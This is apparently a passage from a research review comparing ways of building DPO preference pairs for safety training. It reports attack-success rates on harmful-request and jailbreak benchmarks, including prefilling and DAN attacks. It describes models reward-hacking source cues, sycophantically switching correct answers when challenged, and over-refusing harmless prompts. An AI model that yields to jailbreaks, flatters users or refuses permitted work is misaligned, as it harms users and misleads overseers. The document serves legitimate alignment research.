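In larger models, DPO can change behaviour substantially and still generalise poorly. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training had been removed. They used only the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF in which GPT-4o-mini classified the chosen answer as safe and the rejected one as unsafe. This filter was necessary because GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe.

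After standard DPO, the models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 84% to 89% of held-out pairs, but they still gave harmful answers 23.5% of the time on average across three benchmarks of harmful requests. This was a large improvement, since their rates before DPO ranged from 73% to 94%. However, accuracy on the pairs was a poor guide to which model was safest. Yi had the lowest accuracy but also the lowest rate of harmful answers, at about 10%, while the more accurate Qwen had a rate of about 38%.

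Part of the gap comes from thin coverage in the training data. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts, and the harmful response rate on those test prompts was 29.7% after standard DPO. But the rate was still 16.5% on the better-covered categories.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the order of the training pairs. They had the untrained model answer each prompt and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the pair's safe answer or its unsafe one. If it was closer to the safe answer, the pair counted as easy. Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the pairs into three groups of increasing difficulty. Within each group, training starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a decreasing rate. After each group, the current policy becomes the new reference.

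Replacing the reference should counteract saturation. The policy and reference are identical again, so every margin returns to zero and every gradient weight to ½. The average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers did jump at these points. Comparing methods that use only some of the changes, however, suggests that the order of the pairs matters more:

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference replaced? | Harmful answers |
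|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three groups, random within each | Yes | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool, easy to hard | No | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three groups, growing pool within each | Yes | 9.9% |

The figures are averages over the three models and three benchmarks. Staged-Competence also lowered the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%, with almost no over-refusal. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by less than three percentage points, so these gains would have been hard to predict from it.

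The prefilling attack forces the model to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer. It succeeded on 34% to 60% of requests after standard DPO, compared with 15% to 29% after Staged-Competence. Unlike the Manacá model, which had never learned to start a refusal, these models often refused but could not recover from a harmful start. Staged-Competence made the later words of unsafe answers much less likely as well, which may explain its advantage.

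Replacing the reference has a drawback, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy close only to its latest version rather than the original. Yi's answers deteriorated slightly after five passes through each group, so the researchers used four. The benefit was also much smaller for the original releases of the three models, which gave very few harmful answers before the extra training.

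## An experiment comparing one generator with several

Wang and colleagues' experiment, presented at the second Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, is the main direct evidence on whether safety training suffers when several models write the data. They kept the training method fixed and changed only the preference pairs. The models trained on their own answers were the safest. But the worst results came from one particular way of combining generators, and how those pairs were labelled may matter more than how many models wrote them.

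### The models, the training and the test

The experiment used six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each began with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, half from UltraFeedback for general ability and half from PKU-SafeRLHF for safety.

The next step was DPO training, with three passes over 10,000 preference pairs, a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 8. Every method of building the pairs used the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, so any difference between the trained versions of a model comes from the answers, the labels or chance.

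To test safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 using Meta's usage policy, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. AdvBench requests don't try to disguise their purpose, although the abstract refers to jailbreaking prompts. The attack success rate therefore measures how often a model complies with a direct harmful request.

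In one published example, versions of Llama-2-7B respond to a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Three answers describe such a script or list the features it should have, and each scores 5, although none contains any code. A fourth answer, which apologises, says the model lacks the skills and suggests finding an expert, scores 2. The version trained on its own answers calls the request inappropriate for the platform and scores 1. An answer can thus score 5 for going along with the request without providing usable harmful content.

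### Seven recipes for preference pairs

The seven recipes differ in where the answers came from and in how one answer was selected as the chosen one. The "target" is the model being trained.

| Recipe | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chosen | GPT-4o's | The target's | Source |
| Larger model chosen | A larger model's from the same family | The target's | Source |
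| Human-preferred chosen | The preferred answer in PKU-SafeRLHF | The target's | Source |
| Peer pool | Best of six models' answers | Worst of the six | Reward model |
| Full pool | Best of eleven models' answers | Worst of the eleven | Reward model |
| Human-labelled | The preferred answer in PKU-SafeRLHF | The other answer in PKU-SafeRLHF | The dataset's own labels |
| Self-generated | Best of the target's own answers | Worst of the target's own answers | Reward model |

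The top three recipes are source-labelled, so an answer's origin alone decides whether it is chosen. The peer pool is the six models in the experiment. The full pool adds GPT-4o and four larger models: Llama-2-70B-Chat, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5 model of about 70 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues list the members of each pool and the training settings, but not the reward model that ranked the answers. That makes it hard to judge whether the reward model recognised harm well, favoured refusals, or was related to one of the generators and scored that generator's style more highly.

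### Attack success in the six models

The test has 100 prompts, so each percentage below is also the number of successful attacks. The last column is the unweighted average across models.

| Recipe | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred chosen | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 56.5% |
| Larger model chosen | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 54.8% |
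| GPT-4o chosen | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Peer pool | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28.3% |
| Human-labelled | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Full pool | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Self-generated | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14.3% |

In all six models, self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate and the three source-labelled recipes gave the three highest. Self-generated pairs also had the best average score on GPT-4o's five-point scale in every model, so their lead doesn't depend on counting only the 5s. The recipes rank differently in a separate count based on refusal keywords.

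GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers for one of the seven recipes and judged the results of all of them. Judges tend to favour models trained on their own output, so any such bias would probably have made the GPT-4o recipe look safer than it was. That recipe still performed far worse than the ranked pools.

The full table of safety results has no row for the models before DPO, so a rate of 53% could mean that training on GPT-4o's answers made Llama-2-7B more harmful, had no effect, or helped only a little. Readers can still compare the recipes with each other, but they can't tell from the table alone whether the source-labelled recipes made the models less safe.

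Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF harmless-base and report the same overall pattern, with self-generated answers producing much safer models. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. It does not explain the result, because the source-labelled recipes still used the same labelling rule.

### Loss curves and linear separability

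When the chosen answer came from outside the target model and the rejected one came from the target model itself, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, because attacks still often succeeded after the same training.

The loss fell within a few steps, during the first pass through the data. That pass takes 1,250 steps if the batch size of 8 is the total across the four GPUs, and about 310 if each GPU handled 8 pairs. Every batch in the first pass contains pairs the policy has not seen before, so memorising them cannot explain the low loss. The policy had learned something from at most a few hundred pairs that let it order nearly all the new ones correctly. A consistent difference between two writers would explain this well.

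Harm fits it less well, because harmful answers to different requests have less in common. The policy may still have learned something about harm despite the high attack success, since the Manacá experiments found that a model can assign refusals a high implicit reward and still not write them.

To examine the data more directly, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. When GPT-4o's answers were chosen and the target model's were rejected, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more for self-generated pairs.

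They then plotted attack success against the classifier's loss for all 36 combinations of six recipes and six models. A low classifier loss means that the two kinds of answer are easy to separate. Attack success was high where separation was easiest and lowest where it was moderately easy, a level Wang and colleagues call the "sweet spot". They argue that very easy pairs let the model rely on superficial features, while very hard ones give it too little to learn from.

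A source cue would make the chosen and rejected answers highly separable, but good safety data could too, so the classifier cannot distinguish a source cue from a safety signal. For example, if every chosen answer in a dataset were a plain refusal and every rejected answer gave harmful instructions, the labels would all be right, and a linear classifier could separate the answers almost perfectly from the wording of the refusals.

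The plot also mixes differences between recipes with differences between models. Both pools have the same members whichever model is being trained, so the full pool should give all six models nearly the same pairs. Yet attack success after training on those pairs ranged from 4% in Mistral v0.1 to 39% in Qwen2.5-7B. Differences between the models, such as how readily they refused before DPO, must account for much of that range.

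This matters most for the claim that very low separability is harmful. Self-generated pairs were the safest choice for every model, so the rise in attack success among the datasets that were hardest to separate must come either from pools that were harder to separate than the target's own answers or from differences between models. If it comes mainly from models like Qwen, which had relatively high attack success under every recipe, it is weak evidence about the best separability for any one model.

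The 36 points also leave out the human-labelled pairs. These would have been useful because several models wrote the answers, but the model that wrote an answer did not determine its label. Attack success on these pairs was fairly low, which would support the separability explanation if they were only moderately separable, but count against it if they were as separable as the GPT-4o pairs.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) offers some independent evidence that too much contrast between paired answers can hurt. The researchers had a model write many answers to each prompt, then used reward scores to build DPO pairs from them. The usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave worse results as the number of answers grew.

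The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of answers sampled. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap averages about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 answers and about 5.0 for 100. The researchers chose seven representative points in the distribution of rewards and tested all 21 pairings on four models. Taking the rejected answer from a point above the minimum was crucial for the best performance.

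One model wrote both answers in each of those pairs, so a source cue cannot explain the decline. An extreme contrast in reward may therefore be harmful in itself, and it could account for some of the harm in the source-labelled recipes. This is an inference, because *Finding the Sweet Spot* measured general instruction-following on AlpacaEval 2, not safety. Reward contrast also differs from linear separability, because two answers can be far apart in reward but similar in style.

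### Three controls that failed

If the policy relied on an obvious surface feature, removing that feature should make the trained model safer. Wang and colleagues tested length, formatting and relevance in separate runs. Each pair used the human-preferred answer as the chosen response and the target model's answer as the rejected one. The starting rate of 51% matches Llama-2-7B's.

| Pairs | Attack success | Change |
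|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | |
| Average lengths matched | 49% | −2 points |
| Formatting artifacts removed | 60% | +9 points |
| Equal relevance scores only | 53% | +2 points |

Safety performance dropped noticeably, while scores on general tasks stayed about the same. Answer length seemed a plausible cause. The target model's answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were much longer than the dataset's answers, so DPO could have lowered its loss by training the model to write less. On UltraFeedback prompts, the target model's answers were shorter than the dataset's.

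The formatting artifacts included markers for missing input or output, speaker names such as "User" and "Assistant", and symbols for headings and lists. These would have been easy cues if they appeared mostly in the target's answers. GPT-4 rated each answer's relevance to its prompt from 1 to 5. In a sample of 200, the ratings differed clearly between the two sources, so the researchers kept only pairs with equal ratings and trained the model again.

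None of these changes brought attack success close to the 22% that Llama-2-7B reached with human-labelled pairs. With 100 test prompts, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The length result is therefore compatible with a true fall of up to 16 points, but not with the 29-point fall needed to reach 22%. The apparent rise after removing formatting is also within the margin of error.

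The controls were fairly coarse. Matching the average length of the two sets still allows large length differences within individual pairs, and a five-point scale can miss many differences in relevance. Wang and colleagues also did not combine the controls. If many stylistic traits separate the sources, as in the earlier toy model, the remaining traits still distinguish them after one is removed.

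Wang and colleagues conclude that more complex, latent factors must be involved, but they did not identify the shortcut. The controls make length, formatting and relevance unlikely to be the sole cause. The model may have learned to tell which generator wrote an answer, but this remains a hypothesis.

### Labelling and generation changed together

The recipes change both the number of generators and how the chosen answer is picked. In the self-generated pairs, the target model writes both answers and the reward model ranks them. In the pairs that add GPT-4o as a second generator, GPT-4o's answer is always labeled as chosen and the target model's as rejected, whether or not GPT-4o's answer is safer.

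The ranked pools help to separate the two changes. Attack success averages 55% for the three source-labelled recipes, compared with 22% for the full pool and 14% for self-generated pairs. The source-labelled recipes and the full pool both use data from several models, so about 33 of the 41 points between the source-labelled and self-generated recipes are a difference between two kinds of multi-model data. The remaining 8 points are the difference between the full pool, which has eleven generators, and the self-generated pairs, which have one. A reward model ranks the answers in both.

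Expanding the pool of generators from six models to eleven lowered average attack success from 28% to 22%. Attack success fell by 15 points in Qwen2-7B, 14 in Llama-2-7B and 12 in Mistral v0.3, while the other three models tested changed by 4 points or less. The added generators were larger and may have written safer answers for the reward model to choose, which could have outweighed any harm from the extra variety in style.

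The human-labelled pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF support the same conclusion. Their answers also came from several models, all three of them Alpaca models, yet the dataset's average attack success of 26% is close to that of the ranked pools. The comparison is imperfect because three closely related models presumably differ less in style than GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model do.

The human-labelled recipe is a closer comparison for the one that pairs the human-preferred answer with the target's. Both use the dataset's preferred answers as chosen and differ only in the source of the rejected answers. Replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the target's raised attack success in every model, by 27 to 37 points. The chosen answers cannot be solely responsible for the failure, because they were the same in both recipes.

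The replacement could have done this in at least three ways. It made an answer's source a perfect predictor of its label, which is the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. It also discarded the original judgement about which answer was better, so some labels may now be meaningless or reversed. And it trained the target to make its own answers, including any refusals, less likely.

Incorrect labels could be common. If the target refuses a harmful request and the dataset's preferred answer complies, the source rule trains the model to comply. Kumar and colleagues' classifier flagged most of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. The share could differ for these 10,000 prompts, particularly if Wang and colleagues used the dataset's safety labels instead of its helpfulness labels.

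Harmful chosen answers are a less convincing explanation for the results of the other two source-labelled recipes. GPT-4o and Llama-2-70B-Chat both have extensive safety training and probably refused many of the prompts, but attacks on Llama-2-7B still succeeded 53% and 47% of the time after it was trained on their answers. A bigger problem for these recipes may have been pairs in which both answers were refusals. Such pairs contain no information about harm, and lowering the probability of the target's refusal could reduce refusals more generally through likelihood displacement.

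The source-cue explanation fits the rapid fall in loss and the near-perfect separation, while the labelling explanation fits the large difference between source labels and ranked labels. Both could be true, since labelling responses by source makes the source a perfect cue and leaves the labels unchecked.

To separate the effect of bad labels from that of a source cue, a researcher could keep the same answers from GPT-4o and the target, have a safety judge label each pair, and discard pairs in which both answers are equally safe. If attack success fell to the level of the ranked pools, bad labels would probably be the main cause. If it stayed near 50% even though GPT-4o's answer was safer in every remaining pair, a source cue would be a much stronger explanation. None of the seven recipes includes this comparison.

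### Uncertainty with 100 test prompts

A rate measured on 100 prompts is imprecise. If two trained models have attack success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

For Llama-2-7B, attack success was 10% with self-generated pairs and 25% with the full pool. The standard error of this 15-point difference is 5.3 points, so the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Differences of more than about 2 standard errors are unlikely to come from chance. The table shows the same calculation for all six models, with the increase in attack success over self-generated pairs.

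| Model | Full pool: increase | In standard errors | GPT-4o chosen: increase | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15 points | 2.8 | 43 points | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 points | 2.4 | 40 points | 6.5 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 3 points | 1.4 | 29 points | 6.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 2 points | 0.7 | 49 points | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 points | 0.5 | 39 points | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 points | 1.5 | 37 points | 5.6 |

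The failure of the GPT-4o recipe is far too large to be noise from the choice of test prompts. The advantage of one generator over a ranked pool is much less certain. It is clear only in the two Llama models, and in Qwen2-7B it amounts to three prompts out of 100. Confirming a true difference between 27% and 30% at two standard errors would take about 1,800 prompts per model.

All six differences favour self-generated data. They average 7.8 points, or 3.7 standard errors if the six results are independent. They aren't fully independent, because every model answered the same 100 prompts and several of the models are related, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. A modest advantage for self-generated data still seems more likely than none.

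The standard errors above could be too large or too small. Both versions of a model answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably give a smaller error, but this requires the individual results. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could make them too small. The published table gives one figure for each model and recipe, without a range across repeated runs.

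### General ability and over-refusal

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that multi-model data improves performance on general tasks but harms safety. Their detailed results barely support the claim about general tasks. They averaged scores on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. For each of the six models, the full pool and self-generated pairs gave the same average to two decimal places. The GPT-4o recipe scored one point higher than self-generated pairs on two models and the same on the other four.

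The averages hide a difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses scored 4 to 11 points higher on it than models trained on their own answers, and 6.3 points higher on average. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they scored 1.7 points lower on average, mostly because of a 6-point gap in Mistral v0.3. The full pool produced almost none of the TruthfulQA gain, so variety among the generators is unlikely to be the cause. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues describe all the synthetic recipes as comparable to the human-labelled data, with minimal differences.

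A developer who chose the recipe with self-generated pairs would therefore give up little measured general ability. But the benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and don't measure whether a model writes useful answers to ordinary requests.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal either. They tested safety only on harmful requests, where a model that refuses everything gets a perfect attack success rate of zero. Such a model could still do well on multiple-choice benchmarks if they are scored by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options, without having it write a reply.

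The risk is greatest for the self-generated recipe, which came out safest, because it relies entirely on the unnamed reward model to pick the best of the target's answers. A reward model that scores cautious answers higher would train the target to refuse more often. Kumarage and colleagues' AIDSAFE model refused far more harmless prompts after similar training on its own ranked samples. Some of the advantage of self-generated pairs in these results could also have come with more refusals of harmless prompts.

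## When pairs from different models work

Wang and colleagues' least safe models were trained on pairs in which an answer's source alone decided its label. Other researchers have found that the same kind of rule, always choosing one model's answers over another's, makes a model more capable. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) also tested their trained models for safety, so we can check whether the findings conflict.

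### Learning from two weak models

According to the delta learning hypothesis, preference training can improve a model that can already write better answers than the chosen ones, as long as each chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. In the standard Tülu 3 preference data, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer each of 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but, without having any answers judged, used one small model to write every chosen answer and the next smaller model in the same family to write every rejected one.

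DPO on pairs that favoured Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised the average score on 11 general benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0. Model size was a reasonable guide to response quality, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a similar score of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, and not all of them worked. The student got worse when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones came from the 32B or 14B model. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied.

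In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues found that DPO can extrapolate far beyond a slight difference between answers. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. Headings are a matter of style, so the mechanism that lets a student surpass its teachers could also amplify a source cue.

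Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the correct weights and the weights of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. A higher value means a more accurate model. Training moves the student towards the chosen teacher and away from the rejected one, and it can improve the student if

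$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the similarities are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.10. When the teachers' errors point in random directions and there are many dimensions, $N$ is usually close to zero. In this example, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

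If the theorem extends to safety, which is an inference, the method could fail in two ways. First, the chosen teacher may be more capable but less safe, which would make the first term negative. Second, real models often share weaknesses, so their errors are not random and $N$ may not be small.

### Better general scores, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests, and higher scores are better on all of them. XSTest, HarmBench and WildGuardTest mainly measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests. Do-Anything-Now (DAN), JailbreakTrigger and WildJailbreakTest measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

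| Test | Before DPO | Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | Llama 3B over 1B | Tülu 3 data | Qwen 3B over 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| HarmBench | 98.8 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| DAN | 87.7 | 84.7 | 73.0 | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 96.0 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.6 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 78.8 |
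| Safety average | 93.2 | 92.6 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| General average | 57.2 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

All four datasets lowered the safety average, and nearly all of the loss was on the jailbreak tests. DPO on the Qwen 3B pairs barely changed the average on the three refusal tests (96.2 before, 96.3 after) but cut the jailbreak average from 90.1 to 74.7. The Tülu 3 data cut the jailbreak average to 79.1, even though a judge had ranked answers from a pool of strong models.

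Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, don't bring out useful differences in safety. They also point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with an average of 57.6 against 71.1, so the student may have learned that weakness. The Llama results don't fit the second explanation. Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B on all three tests, yet the student trained to prefer Llama 3B's answers dropped from 90.1 to 82.0 on the jailbreak average.

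The datasets that improved general ability the most also reduced safety the most. The general gains were 2.1, 3.9, 5.8 and 6.2 points, and the corresponding safety losses were 0.6, 3.9, 5.9 and 7.7. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would make sense if preference training on general prompts gradually weakens earlier safety training, regardless of where the answers come from.

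### Pairs in recent open models

OLMo 2, a family of open models, follows the Tülu 3 recipe, including preference data that is partly on-policy. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares learning rates for DPO using an average score that leaves out safety, so a drop in safety like Tülu 3's would not show up in it.

Its successor, Olmo 3, uses both ways of building pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for the instruction-following version. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 more were conversations of several turns. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers paired good answers with much worse ones because simply imitating the good answers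 no longer helped.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs, which come from the same two Qwen models. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a mechanism for spreading the load across them had changed the top-choice subnetwork for 54% of tokens. With this mechanism switched off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning. A poor result after DPO can therefore come from the training set-up rather than the pairs.

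Blank and colleagues found a different side effect in Olmo 3 7B. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, challenged each answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. This rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised it to 35%, while training only on the judged pairs produced less than half of the original increase. Reversing the labels on the Qwen pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%.

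The pairs contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was asking for a missing detail. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that a data-attribution method ranked as most responsible had little effect. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Qwen3-32B gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

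Giving in to a user is different from helping with a harmful request, but a weakness to jailbreaks could plausibly spread the same way, through pairs that contain no jailbreaks.

### What the reward measures when one model always wins

Blank and colleagues explain this transfer by working out which reward best fits such labels. Suppose generator C writes every chosen answer and generator R every rejected one. Given two answers, the odds that C wrote $y_1$ and R wrote $y_2$, and not the other way round, are

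$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that each generator gives to an answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is the difference between two rewards, so the best-fitting reward is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This reward measures how strongly an answer suggests that C wrote it. It combines every difference between the two models, including accuracy, style and willingness to refuse. If C is better at mathematics, recognising C's work partly means recognising good mathematics. The same labels can therefore teach the reward model both a useful skill and cues to which model wrote an answer.

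DPO can also greatly magnify a small difference. With this reward, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $(p_C/p_R)^{1/\beta}$ and rescales. In a toy example where every answer is either a refusal or a compliance, C refuses a request 85% of the time, while R and the reference policy refuse it 90% of the time. C's odds of refusing are then 0.63 times R's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by $0.63^{10}$, or about 0.01, which lowers the refusal rate from 90% to about 8%. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves the refusal rate in the same direction.

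Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single stylistic trait predicts the label in such data. If the trait appears in a fraction $p_c$ of C's answers and $p_r$ of R's, a classifier that sees only that trait has an accuracy of

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If C uses bold text in 70% of its answers and R in 20%, a reward model can identify the chosen answer 75% of the time from bold text alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

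Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a dataset of judged answers by many models and generated new answers from fixed pairs of models. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo-2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. During training, the implicit reward was about 27% better at ordering the fixed pairs than the original ones across the models tested, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. On mathematics problems, a classifier using only formatting features could perfectly separate the answers of one pair of models.

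They then drew the answers from nine models and used each model's benchmark scores, rather than a judge, to choose the preferred answer. Three of the four students improved more than they had with fixed pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. The judged data still did much better, so greater variety among the generators solved only part of the problem.

More generators helped here, which seems to contradict *More is Less*, but in both studies pairs labelled by source did worse than pairs ranked from a pool. Curci and colleagues didn't test safety, so their results don't show whether the pool would also beat a single generator on harmlessness.

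The conflict with Geng and colleagues is harder to resolve. They found that fixed pairs matched the judged OLMo 2 data for training OLMo-2-7B-SFT, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8. Answer length may explain some of the conflict. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of Curci and colleagues' pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues' chosen answers, from Qwen 3B, were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. However, Curci and colleagues also got poor results from OLMo pairs that differed little in length.

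### A better generator and a better answer

A stronger generator doesn't always write the better answer, so *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between two generators from the gap in quality between their answers in a given pair.

One study of the gap between generators trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems. The 3-billion-parameter model s1-3B wrote every rejected answer, and increasingly capable models wrote the chosen ones. Using stronger models for the chosen answers made little difference to Nemotron-8B's performance in mathematics but improved it in science and coding. The average gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers also grew. On a five-point scale for whether each step of reasoning followed from the last, it was 0.96 when s1-7B wrote the chosen answers and 2.08 when Nemotron-49B did.

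They also used these quality ratings to select individual pairs. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500. The labels' usefulness therefore varies a lot between pairs, even when the generators stay the same.

In another experiment, Nemotron-4B wrote both answers in each pair, and Lee and colleagues varied whether each answer was correct. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% before DPO to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards with every combination, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. A better benchmark score after DPO therefore doesn't prove that the student learned the property the labels were supposed to represent.

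None of these experiments measured safety, but the distinction matters for safety too. Even when one generator refuses harmful requests more often overall, both may refuse a particular request. Selecting pairs for good reasoning would not solve this, because a harmful answer can be well reasoned.

### Models that learn from one another's curated outputs

The studies described so far use fixed generators. In practice, developers may train a model on other models' outputs, and may later train those models on its outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses this loop for two models. Each model repeatedly trains on real data and on synthetic data, some of which people have selected according to their preferences.

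The two models provably settle at a stable point if the share of real data is high enough. When one model's developers add more human-selected data, the effect on its average reward at that point depends on the direction in which the data pushes the model and on how the other model's response changes that push. If the other model's response has a strong effect, data that would improve the model on its own can make it worse.

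Their numerical example has a text model and an image model. Human selection pushes the text model in the direction $(1, -1)$, and only the first coordinate counts towards its reward. This push alone would raise the reward, but the interaction changes it to $(-0.5, -2.5)$, so the reward falls. The example illustrates the algebra better than the long-run behaviour, because repeated updates with these numbers would move away from the stable point.

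An experiment with two image generators provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues simulated people's preferences with a colour score that rewarded one model for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Raising the share of selected data in the warm-colour model's training set from 50% to 60% improved its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting where more than 30% did.

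The parallel with safety data is an inference, because neither the theory nor the experiments concern harmlessness, and the models train on selected examples rather than preference pairs. If two developers disagree about what counts as a safe answer, each may pass its own standard to the other through shared data, and adding carefully selected answers may not correct this.

### Why the results differ

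Geng and colleagues' fixed pairs and Wang and colleagues' source-labelled pairs used similar rules but differed in several other ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers | Written by the model in training | Written by a smaller, separate model |
| Prompts | 10,000 from a safety dataset | About 265,000 on varied subjects |
| Safety before DPO | Not in the main results | Average score of 93.2 |
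| What decides the label | Source | Model size |
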